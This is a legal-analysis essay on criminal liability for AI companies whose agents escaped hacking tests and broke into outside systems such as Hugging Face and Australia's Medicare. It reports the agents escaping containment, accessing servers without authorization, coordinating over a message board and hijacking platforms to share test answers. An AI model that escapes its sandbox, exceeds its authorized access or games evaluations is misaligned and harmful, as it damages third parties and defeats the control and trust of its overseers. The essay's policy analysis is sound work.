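Suppose an engineer at an AI company schedules a hacking test in which AI agents are assigned to attack only machines the company owns. The engineer checks the CFAA, whose main offence is intentional access without authorization, and the test looks lawful. If an agent later escapes the test environment and enters a stranger's server, a prosecutor would have to explain which of the engineer's actions was the crime.

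If conduct becomes criminal because prosecutors have new priorities, nobody could have learned that from the statute. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) unintentionally illustrates this problem. It says prosecutors could plausibly argue that a company was reckless if it disabled an agent's safeguards, and it warns of criminal and civil exposure that "did not exist just a few months ago". Congress had not changed the offences in those months. The president had signed an executive order telling prosecutors to prioritise hacking with AI, but as Alston & Bird notes, the order does not expand the CFAA.

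Officials have done little to clarify the law. FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should go after people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That is almost exactly the guilty-mind view and, on what is publicly known, would exclude OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. Attorney general Todd Blanche said only that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law (Tucker reports both remarks).

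The fair-warning argument is weaker for a large company with its own lawyers than for a scrap collector. Since July, every AI developer has also had reason to know that agents can escape from tests. But a developer can know that something is dangerous without knowing that a statute forbids it.

### A law that critics already call too broad

For decades, critics mostly complained that the CFAA covered too much. Only about 2,000 computers were connected to the internet when Congress enacted the law in 1986, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), a paper from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The law gradually became a way to enforce terms of service that almost nobody reads, and it discouraged security researchers and journalists from looking for flaws.

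Authorization is so vague a concept that the intent requirement is much of what keeps ordinary computer users out of court. If Congress made it a crime to be reckless about unauthorized access, the operators of search engines and security scanners could face charges. A search engine's crawler follows links and copies the pages it finds, and its operator knows that some of them will be private files left open by mistake. Security companies scan huge numbers of machines for known flaws, and a scanner will occasionally get further into one than its operator wanted. Like AI developers, these operators can foresee the kind of accident but not where it will happen.

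Ordinary software faults could raise similar questions. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a customer sued over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a vehicle's system. A federal court in Georgia found that the complaint adequately alleged intent under the CFAA. Cohen and colleagues cite this ruling to support claims against AI companies, but people worried about the law's breadth would take it as a warning, because faulty updates are common. However, it was a civil ruling on what the customer alleged, and Porsche had at least meant to send the update.

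The worry about breadth is most persuasive against negligence or strict liability. Recklessness covers only unjustifiable risks, and most jurors would probably think that running a search engine is justified. Still, an operator might not know for certain whether a jury agreed until the end of a trial, and a researcher who couldn't afford a lawyer might stop scanning.

### A serious intrusion with nobody to answer for it

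Johnson reports an argument that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made at a Senate hearing. Ohm said that if you took any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", it would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm's substitution supplies the human intent that Bailey and Raj cannot find, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI committed a crime, but it shows how odd the result is. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whoever carried it out, yet a company seems to escape prosecution because its software did what its staff could not lawfully have done. The legal news site Above the Law thought that OpenAI's test lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness because the company had tried to contain the model, but it did not find "It's OK if a robot does it" a satisfying answer.

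Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper about AI agents that hire people to commit crimes, says Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004. Manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products. Matthias argued that they cannot foresee or control what some autonomous machines will do, so society must either ban these machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

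Krook also discusses the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly to blame. OpenAI had a version of this problem, because its on-call staff knew about the agents' message board but the leaders who handled a later alert did not.

Defenders of the guilty-mind requirement reply that courts can award damages and regulators can impose fines even when a company has committed no crime. They are right about the law, but somebody has to be willing to bring a civil suit. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026).

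### Repeating a test after an escape

Matthias's responsibility gap exists only where the manufacturer could not have foreseen the harm. Alston & Bird's conclusion that intent is hard to prove when an agent acts independently is limited in a similar way, because it "assumes there are no prior similar incidents". Yet in the same advisory, the firm tells clients that an agent will eventually go rogue.

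Suppose a company runs a hacking test, and an AI agent escapes and reads a stranger's files. The company fixes the flaw and repeats the test, but another agent gets out through a different flaw. The company fixes that one too and schedules a third run. Nobody there wants another intrusion, and the repairs are evidence of this.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance, and that a repeat would be at least "knowing". But Congress deliberately made intention, not knowledge, the test for the CFAA's information offence, so Bailey's reading of the statute probably still holds for the third run even if Kajunju is right.

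By then, the reasons for requiring a guilty mind protect the company much less. It has had a fair opportunity to avoid the harm, which is what Hart thought mattered. In *Staples*, prosecutors had to prove that the owner knew what his rifle could do, and this company knows what its agents can do. Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock the cage, though he hesitated to say the models were quite like that. The company's best defence is now the wording of the statute, which a judge might have to follow even if they thought the company deserved punishment.

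It is less clear what OpenAI knew when it resumed its cybersecurity tests after the alert of 5 July. In May its agents had hijacked the coding platform RubyGems and the German wiki to share test answers. These incidents are evidence that OpenAI knew what its agents might do only if someone there had noticed them by July.

This gives companies a reason not to monitor their agents closely. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact as knowing it. Alston & Bird thinks the doctrine might apply to an organization that runs highly capable agents while deliberately avoiding questions about how they complete their tasks. But a company that merely neglects to read its logs has not deliberately avoided anything. And even where the doctrine applies, it establishes only knowledge, so it would not by itself prove the intentional access that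 the CFAA requires.

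## The view that existing criminal law already reaches the companies

Some lawyers think prosecutors could bring a case under existing law. Michael Zweiback, who used to run the cyber section of the federal prosecutors' office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent gets loose and does substantial damage, he said, the department has to decide whether to make an example of the company. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* compared OpenAI's first announcement with the elements of a CFAA offence and found that the models had met each one by intentionally accessing protected computers without authorization and obtaining information.

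A prosecutor would still have to connect both the agents' acts and a guilty state of mind to somebody a court can convict. Several legal doctrines exist for doing this, some much older than computers.

### Replacing the agent with an employee

The simplest argument for a criminal charge compares the agent with a human hacker. Alston & Bird advised clients in July that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to enter another organization's systems would certainly be committing a crime. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, made the same comparison a week later. On 30 September, Paul Ohm suggested to the Senate that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read as a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

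This test shows that most of what a hacking case requires is already established. Nobody disputes that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission and took private code. But the test also adds a human being, which is the part missing from the actual case. Similarly, if a storm dropped a branch on a parked car, replacing "the branch" with "a man with a hammer" in the insurer's report would make it describe a crime, but the car's owner still couldn't have anyone arrested.

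AI agents are much more like people than branches are. They picked Hugging Face as a target for a reason, and some of them wrote down their doubts about authorization. Many people understandably find the test convincing, but a court would need a legal rule that lets it treat the agent's reasoning as the company's.

Ohm made the strongest statement for the view that a crime took place, but he does not seem to think that present criminal law is enough. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he sees a place for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the hacking statutes. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he told the senators "we do need new laws". He also told Liu's publication that existing state and federal laws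 may apply to the incident, but that he expected "a lot of confusing case law". *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) quotes him as saying that AI agents "are exposing gaps in the legal frameworks" that protect people from cyberattacks.

### Causing a crime through an innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with people who get somebody else to do the forbidden act. If that other person is a small child or doesn't know what is going on, lawyers call them an *innocent agent*, and the law treats the person who used them as the one who committed the crime.

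The classic English case is *R v Michael* (1840). A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse didn't think the baby needed any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. Some days later the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The court held the mother guilty of murder, although she had not planned for the boy to give the baby the laudanum.

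The US federal rule is section 2(b) of Title 18. Anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as if they had committed the crime, provided that the act would be an offence "if directly performed by him or another". This is rather like Ohm's test, because the court has to imagine a person performing the act directly. Congress also did not specify that a human being must actually perform it. Australia's equivalent, section 11.3 of the *Criminal Code*, is less promising for a prosecutor because it concerns procuring the conduct of "another person".

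Section 2(b) would work well against a user who tells an AI agent to break into a competitor's server. It is harder to apply to the 2026 cases because of the word "willfully". In *United States v. Gabriel* (1997), the Second Circuit interpreted the section as covering a defendant who has the mental state the underlying crime requires and intentionally causes someone else to do the act. For hacking, that means a human who wanted the unauthorized access, and nobody has identified one at OpenAI or Anthropic.

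Soon after the attack, the developer Laurie Voss went through many of these theories in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026). Voss compares innocent agency to ordering a dog to attack someone. The dog can't form a criminal intent, so the law looks to the owner's, but an owner who gave no order had no such intent. Voss finds this hard to accept. If someone tells a bot to make as much money as possible and it robs a bank, Voss thinks somebody must have committed a crime.

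*Michael* helps to explain why the doctrine doesn't go that far. The mother did not foresee who would give the poison, when, or how much, but she was still convicted because she wanted the baby to die. A hacker who uses an agent to attack a competitor is in the same position, even if the agent uses a method the hacker has never heard of. Voss's bank robbery is different because the human never had the criminal purpose, and more detail about the method would not change that.

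A prosecutor might try to get around this with *Pereira v. United States* (1954), in which the Supreme Court held that a person "causes" a use of the mail if they can reasonably foresee it, even without intending it. On that definition, OpenAI arguably caused the intrusion. But Pereira had set out to cheat a wealthy widow. Foreseeability mattered only to whether he had caused a bank to post her cheque to another bank, and the crime still required intent to defraud.

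State law could be more flexible. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who causes an innocent agent's conduct needs only the kind of fault the offence requires to be liable for it, so recklessness would be enough for an offence that can be committed recklessly. This rule doesn't help with the CFAA, which has no offence of reckless access.

The only real example Voss could find of a bot committing a crime ended without a prosecution. A Swiss art collective gave a program $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random items from illegal online markets, and in 2014 it bought ten ecstasy pills. The police seized the program in January 2015, kept it for three months, then dropped the case and returned everything except the drugs. The artists had chosen markets where drugs were on sale, so they were more directly connected to the crime than an AI developer whose agent leaves a test. But a decision not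 to prosecute sets no precedent, and the police may have thought the case too silly to pursue.

### A company's liability for its employees

American law makes it fairly easy to convict a company when an employee has committed a crime. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), prosecutors charged the railroad and its assistant traffic manager with paying illegal rebates to favoured customers. The railroad argued that it should not be criminally liable for its employees' acts. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that corporations can act only through their agents. As Just Security summarises the rule, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and intends, at least in part, to benefit the company.

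A company can be convicted of an employee's crime even if it had forbidden the conduct. A purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel in Oregon threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't pay into a fund for promoting the city. His managers had told him not to take part in such a boycott, but the Ninth Circuit still upheld the company's conviction in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972).

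If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been OpenAI employees, the company would face a serious risk of criminal liability. They were working on a task that OpenAI had set, and OpenAI's rules against leaving the test environment would probably not have protected it. Voss reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil compares the issue to a nightclub's liability for its bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer is too rough with customers at the door, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents look more like the rough bouncer, since they were still trying to solve the test. A defence lawyer could reply that cheating only spoiled OpenAI's measurements. But liability depends on whom the employee meant to benefit, and the company need not have gained anything.

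Weil himself rejects this route because AI models are neither people nor employees. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law that judges often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, each of whom consents to it. An employee is one kind of agent in this sense. Its commentary classifies computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The technical term "AI agent" could therefore mislead in a courtroom by suggesting a legal status that the software doesn't have.

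A second obstacle is that in a case like *New York Central*, the company's guilt derives from an employee who had a guilty mind. A court that called an AI model an employee would therefore also have to find that the model could commit a crime. Above the Law comes close to this when it argues that the models were deliberately trying to get into Hugging Face. It draws on "The Phantom Agent", a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, which argues that legal intent should be understood by its function, regardless of any inner experience behind it. According to Voss, Gervais and Nay would treat AI systems as agents without legal personhood and attribute the systems' actions to the humans behind them. Voss agrees with this as a proposal but thinks no existing law provides for it.

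Just Security expects criminal liability through AI to become "increasingly likely" for companies as they hand over more decisions to it. The closest decision it cites is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal did not need to find that anyone at Air Canada, or the chatbot, had a guilty mind.

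### Adding up what employees know

If the software can't be the guilty employee, a prosecutor can look for one among the human staff. This is hard at OpenAI because different people held different pieces of information. The American doctrine of *collective knowledge* deals with this problem, and its leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than the limit, and the bank filed no reports at the time. Some employees may have known about the withdrawals but not that they had to be reported, while others knew the rules. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, approved this instruction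 because it feared that companies could otherwise escape liability by dividing up their work so that no person knew enough.

This reasoning seems to fit OpenAI quite well. Different groups of staff had seen different warnings between late May and 5 July. If a court added these together, it would treat the company as having known before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents were cooperating, getting online and possibly taking over machines. The company could not then defend itself by saying that its leaders hadn't heard of the message board.

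However, a company's combined knowledge can only include things that somebody knew, and nobody at OpenAI knew, while it was happening, that its agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. The CFAA's main offences also require intentional access. In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990), a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that a company can have the combined knowledge of its employees but held that specific intent cannot be combined in the same way.

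Critics object to the doctrine itself, because it can make a company guilty even when every employee is innocent. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that *Bank of New England* was really about a bank that deliberately avoided the truth, and that lawyers had read too much into it. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury combine what different employees knew to prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims. That was a civil case, however, and *Bank of New England* has not been overruled.

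The type of offence also matters. The bank as an institution had a duty to file reports and failed to file them, whereas hacking statutes punish an act of entry. It is less natural to say that a company entered a computer because five people in different offices each knew something worrying.

### The calls to charge OpenAI in Australia

After Australia's prime minister revealed the Medicare breach, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). He also wanted OpenAI's officers to be held accountable. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, did not go as far, but said that letting the hack go "unchallenged" would set a poor precedent. She also thought it disingenuous to call the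 agent "misaligned", since developers program such models to overcome obstacles.

Neither of them is a lawyer, and Walsh mainly argued that OpenAI could easily have prevented the hack by disconnecting the computer from the internet. If so, OpenAI was careless, but the main Australian hacking offence requires intention and knowledge. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that AI agents are "a poor fit" for that kind of offence, because an agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the person or company that deployed the agent, which Hattie expects to be "very difficult" if it acted in ways nobody directed or foresaw.

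Australia has an unusual way of proving what a company intended. Under Part 2.5 of the *Criminal Code*, a court can attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that expressly or tacitly authorised or permitted an offence. Prosecutors can prove that authorisation or permission through the board or a senior manager, or by showing that the company had a "corporate culture" that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question, or failed to maintain one that required compliance. Corporate culture includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices, in the whole company or in the part where the relevant activities take place.

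This route alone might not require any individual to have a guilty mind. For example, a company's written rules might forbid testing agents on outside systems, while its engineers know that managers never stop a test when an agent gets out of the test environment. An Australian court could still find that the company permitted the intrusions, even if no single manager decided to allow them.

The prosecutor would still have to prove the physical part of the crime. Under Part 2.5, a company is responsible for the acts of its employees, officers and agents, with "agent" having its ordinary legal meaning. The prosecutor would probably rely on the acts of the staff who started the Medicare agent, rather than on the AI agent's own acts, because under Australian law a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it.

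The evidence about OpenAI's culture is also thinner for Medicare than for Hugging Face. The Medicare agent broke in before the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and the only earlier warnings staff are known to have seen date from late May. Later events could help show that a lax attitude already existed, but they could not prove anyone had tolerated the same behaviour before June. Evidence of careless testing would also not quite establish a culture of tolerating illegal access.

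Distance is a smaller problem because the Australian offences can apply to conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, although the attorney-general must consent before a prosecutor charges a foreign company for conduct wholly overseas. The corporate-culture provisions are a bigger concern because they are almost untested. The Australian Law Reform Commission found in a 2020 review that prosecutors had rarely used them. The Medicare case could become an early test, since Albanese has promised "legal consequences" and the government's taskforce is considering law enforcement as well as legislation.

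### The worm author and the AI developer

Cohen and colleagues use Robert Tappan Morris's conviction to support a CFAA case against AI companies, because his worm spread and caused damage without further direction from him. Morris did not choose which computers the worm would enter and couldn't control it once he had released it, but he was still guilty of intentional access.

OpenAI cannot escape liability just because nobody there selected Hugging Face or approved the agents' individual steps, although this is a common defence. If somebody had released the agents in order to break into strangers' systems, that decision alone would have been enough for liability.

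But Morris meant his worm to get into other people's computers. His case would resemble OpenAI's if he had been testing how fast the worm spread on a closed laboratory network and it had escaped through a connection he thought was secure. He might then have been reckless, perhaps very reckless, but he would not have intended to access anyone else's computer.

Edaqa Mortoray, a programmer, thinks this kind of distinction lets AI companies off too easily. Mortoray (2026) argues in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?* that the intent lies in the design. A company decides what material a model learns from, which answers its trainers reward, what tools the model has and whether it can reach the internet. The companies involved have advertised that their models can analyse security, which includes finding ways to break in. Mortoray argues that when such a model does break in, it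 is behaving as the company built it to behave.

These choices show that the companies wanted models to be able to hack, just as a locksmiths' college wants its students to be able to open other people's doors. But to prove a crime, a prosecutor needs evidence that somebody wanted this ability used without permission. The Justice Department has been reluctant to infer such intent from design alone. In an August 2025 speech about digital assets, which according to Just Security is also relevant to AI, the acting head of the department's criminal division said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". The AI companies are in a weaker position than most software authors, though, because they were running the agents themselves.

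Mortoray also argues that intent carries over from one target to another, so someone who tries to hack one system and ends up in a different one still intended to hack. That is right if the first target was also off limits. The closest case is Anthropic's tests, in which staff told Claude Opus 4.7 to break into a company they meant to be fictional, and the model attacked a real one with the same name. Breaking into a machine with its owner's permission is not a crime, so there was no criminal intent to carry over.

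The argument is even weaker in the Medicare incident. According to Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026), OpenAI had asked that agent for figures on Australia's spending on medicines, and nobody had asked it to hack anything.

Mortoray makes a better point about evidence. AI companies keep most details of their training private, so outsiders can't tell which behaviours surprised the company and which it had rewarded. Prosecutors could demand those records. OpenAI has acknowledged training its internal research model to be highly persistent, but that isn't the same as training it to trespass. If the records showed that trainers had knowingly rewarded agents for getting into outside systems, the company would look much more like Morris.

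### Reckless testing under the present statute

Zweiback spoke of recklessness rather than intention. Cohen and colleagues point to (a)(5)(B), the CFAA's offence of recklessly causing damage. They suggest that a company might have disregarded a known risk if it told a highly capable model to exploit software, deliberately disabled its safeguards, and left it with internet access, even if restricted.

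Some striking evidence supports that description. In May, researchers including some from OpenAI published a paper on ExploitGym. Voss reports that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in their tests, but 90 did not count because the model used a different vulnerability from the one assigned. The researchers also repeated the test with OpenAI's normal safety filters on. The filters stopped the model before its first action in 88.2% of runs, and no exploit attempt got through in the rest. Two months later, OpenAI ran the test without those filters.

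Above the Law defends OpenAI by comparing its test to a car crash test, which does not become a crime because somebody removed the brakes. Developers have to turn off some safeguards to find out what a model can do. This defence is reasonable as long as the model is securely contained during the test, but by early July OpenAI had reasons to doubt that its containment was secure.

Even so, a jury could find OpenAI reckless and still have to acquit it under (a)(5)(B), which also requires intentional access. Cohen and colleagues quote this requirement but do not explain which human intended the access. Their theory therefore depends on one of the other routes to establish that intent.

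Prosecutors have struggled to convict companies even under laws that punish recklessness. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died when a Ford Pinto caught fire. Prosecutors alleged that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company (Just Security describes this case and the next). After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. According to Voss, investigators had found that Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Prosecutors instead charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

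OpenAI's closest equivalent to that driver may be the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the ExploitGym run did not have to stop. But Arizona makes it a crime to recklessly endanger another person, and the CFAA has no equivalent crime for endangering someone else's computer.

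## The view that hacking law should cover reckless and careless use of agents

In the autumn of 2026, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed something close to a crime of recklessly endangering someone else's computer. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA so that prosecutors could charge the people who build and run AI agents for break-ins that nobody ordered. Supporters of this approach can accept that the current statute doesn't cover the companies, because they think it needs to change.

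### What the bill would do

Hawley announced the plan on 29 September and chaired a Senate hearing on AI agents the next day. Roll Call reports that he called AI agents "a product" at the hearing and said a company that makes one recklessly should be responsible if the agent shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room.

The most detailed public account of the bill is a Chinese-language news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. It describes separate rules for operators and developers, both carrying criminal and civil liability. Operators would be liable if their agents' hacking recklessly caused damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

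The rule for operators is unclear because the Chinese wording mixes knowledge with recklessness: it describes someone who clearly knows that the agent will "recklessly" cause harm. It probably means that the operator knowingly runs the agent and consciously disregards the risk of damage. This is consistent with Roll Call's description of the rule as covering "reckless deployment". If prosecutors had to prove that the operator knew the agent would hack somebody, the bill would do little about cases like those of 2026.

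The two accounts differ more seriously about developers. Roll Call, describing Hawley's plan before the bill came out, wrote of "reckless design", which would require that a developer saw the risk and went ahead. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, under which a developer who never thought about the risk could be guilty. A negligence standard would be a big change to a statute in which even recklessness now matters only for causing damage. But it would remove a company's incentive to protect itself by not reading its logs.

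葉 doesn't set maximum sentences or define "operator", "developer" or "reasonable safeguard". Those definitions could decide many cases. For instance, a company that customizes another company's model and rents out the result might count as a developer, an operator or both.

The bill would also let both the federal and state attorneys general prosecute operators and developers, including for attempts and conspiracies. Only federal prosecutors can now bring criminal charges under the CFAA, so if they decline to charge a company, no one else can prosecute it under that statute. Covering attempts probably matters less, because American courts normally convict people of an attempt only if they intended to commit the crime. That part of the bill would mainly help against people who deliberately use an agent to attack a victim.

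Reports differ on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, said they had "announced" it. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they "have introduced" it, but a day later LaCasse wrote of "plans" to do so. No committee is known to have voted on it by early December.

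Congress is at least willing to consider criminal penalties for AI companies. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act. It would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). But protecting children is an easier cause, and most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee seemed more worried about falling behind China.

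The GUARD Act puts its new crimes in their own chapter of Title 18, according to the text reproduced by Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation. Hawley and Murphy's bill would instead put rules about AI into the general hacking statute. Leonard Bailey's objection that hacking laws should be technology neutral is therefore stronger against their bill, though they could meet it by moving the offences out of that statute.

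### One intrusion under both laws

Suppose a freight company rents an AI agent and tells it to audit the company's own network for weaknesses. The agent's developer has advertised how good it is at hacking. Twice in one month, the company's security manager receives an alert that the agent has been scanning strangers' computers. The audit is due on Friday, so the manager leaves the agent connected. On its next run, the agent finds a leaked password for a dental clinic's server, logs in and corrupts the appointment records. The clinic spends $30,000 on repairs.

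Under the current CFAA, probably nobody has committed a crime. The manager intended access only to the company's own network, and the developer had even less connection to the clinic. The offences of reckless and accidental damage both require an intentional intrusion.

Under the bill, a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone wanted to get into the clinic's server. The two alerts are good evidence that the manager knew of the risk, and meeting a deadline is a poor reason for taking it. The developer clearly knew that the agent could hack, so the case against the developer would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The table shows how the results might change with the facts.

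| Change to the facts | Present CFAA | The bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| There were no alerts, and the manager had restricted the agent to the company's own addresses | No offence | The freight company was probably not reckless |
| The developer supplied no means of restricting the agent to listed addresses | No offence | The developer may be guilty even if the freight company is not |
| The agent only read the clinic's files, and the clinic paid investigators to find out what it had seen | No offence | The cost may count as "loss", if the word keeps its present meaning |
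| The manager told the agent to break into the clinic | The manager is guilty | The manager is guilty, and the developer may be too |

The last row shows how far the developer's offence might extend. The reported wording does not limit it to agents that act on their own initiative. At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described a model that guided attackers into the control network of a water facility (葉 reports this too). The attackers are criminals under existing law, and under a "should have known" standard the model's developer might be one too.

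The bill's effect on the real incidents is less predictable. OpenAI had seen warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, which points to recklessness, but it had also cancelled credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, says OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unreported software flaw in a service that supplied the test machines with downloads. A jury would have to decide whether OpenAI disregarded the danger or tried but failed to do enough about it.

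Anthropic says it didn't know that its test machines were connected to the internet. If so, it was probably not reckless as an operator. But it was also the developer, and it had told its models to hack and hadn't checked the connection, so a prosecutor could argue that its safeguards were unreasonable. The company could therefore be guilty as a developer even if it was innocent as an operator. In any case, the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could apply only to intrusions that happen after it becomes law.

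### Britain and Australia

Mishcon de Reya identified a similar gap in Britain two days after OpenAI's first announcement. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act requires an intent to secure unauthorised access, and the firm saw no such intent in what OpenAI described. The firm asked whether, and when, it should be a crime to "negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm".

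That wording would be broader than the American bill in one respect, because it concerns what a system is capable of. A general-purpose model that can write working exploits has that capability before it has harmed anyone, and so does much of the software that security testers use. Parliament would presumably want to require actual harm as well, or at least a serious risk of it. Section 3ZA of the Act already covers acts that create a significant risk of serious damage, but only if the accused knows that the act is unauthorised. A narrower reform could drop the knowledge requirement for people who release or run autonomous systems.

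Australia is preparing AI safety legislation, which may or may not include a new hacking offence. The simplest change would be to extend the main hacking offence, which now requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised, to cover recklessness about authorisation. But that would also expose ordinary computer users to prosecution, and the access itself would still have to be intentional. An offence aimed at people who run agents would therefore need to prohibit a different act, such as deploying an agent without adequate controls.

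### Crimes of creating a danger

Offences of this kind are common outside computer law. The *Model Penal Code* makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes it a crime for employers to fail to protect the public, as far as is reasonably practicable, from risks their business creates. In 1993 the Court of Appeal held that the Science Museum in London could be convicted for exposing the public to a risk of Legionnaires' disease from its cooling towers, without proof that anyone outside had breathed in the bacteria.

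These laws punish the choice to create a danger, so they can apply even when nobody chose the victim. An engineer who connects a poorly contained agent to the internet has made such a choice, whatever the agent does next. But both laws protect life and health, while most of the intrusions of 2026 exposed data or cost money, so the comparison fits Hawley's hospital better than a private code repository.

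American courts have gone further in a line of cases, holding senior managers criminally liable because of their position. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs and repackaged them under its own label. After it shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs, a jury convicted him without proof that he knew about the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), reasoning that Congress could put the burden on someone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

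The defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975) was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and later in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates, but he admitted the trouble in two cities showed the system was not working perfectly. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and a fine of $250. It held that a manager is guilty if they had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to, unless they were powerless to do so.

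An AI company that repeats a test after an agent escapes is in a similar position to the company in *Park*. Its chief executive may not know about the particular flaw, but knows that the people in charge of containment have already failed once. Under the rule in *Park*, an OpenAI leader with the authority to stop the tests could not use ignorance of the agents' message board as a defence.

But the courts built this doctrine on food and drug laws that contain no word such as "intentionally", and it does not automatically apply to other crimes. Murphy said executives could face jail if their products cause damage, but the reported provisions concern operators and developers and do not mention a manager's position. An executive who personally ignored warnings could be guilty of recklessness under the ordinary rules. Convicting one who simply held the top job would require Congress to write the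 doctrine into the bill or judges to read it in.

### Who controls the risk

One argument for this view is that the law should put pressure on whoever can prevent the harm. Hugging Face could not have inspected OpenAI's test environment because it did not know the test was running. OpenAI decided how to isolate the agents, which safeguards to remove and whether to continue after an alert. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, similarly wants responsibility to fall on those most able to protect and compensate victims. However, its proposal concerns civil liability, and the ability to prevent harm is a better reason for making a company pay damages than for imprisoning someone.

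Supporters also expect the threat of prosecution to change what companies do. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that the ExploitGym run could continue, stopping it would have meant losing time and computing power, while continuing carried no obvious criminal risk for anyone. If a reckless decision could lead to charges, the staff might have called a lawyer or a senior manager, and the run might have ended two weeks before the attack.

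That is plausible, but no country has yet applied such an offence to AI companies, so there is no direct evidence. Research on other corporate crime is only mildly encouraging. *What Works?*, a 2016 review of the studies by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, found that combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties, reduced offending more reliably than any single measure. If AI companies behave similarly, the bill would work best alongside regular outside checks, which it isn't reported to require.

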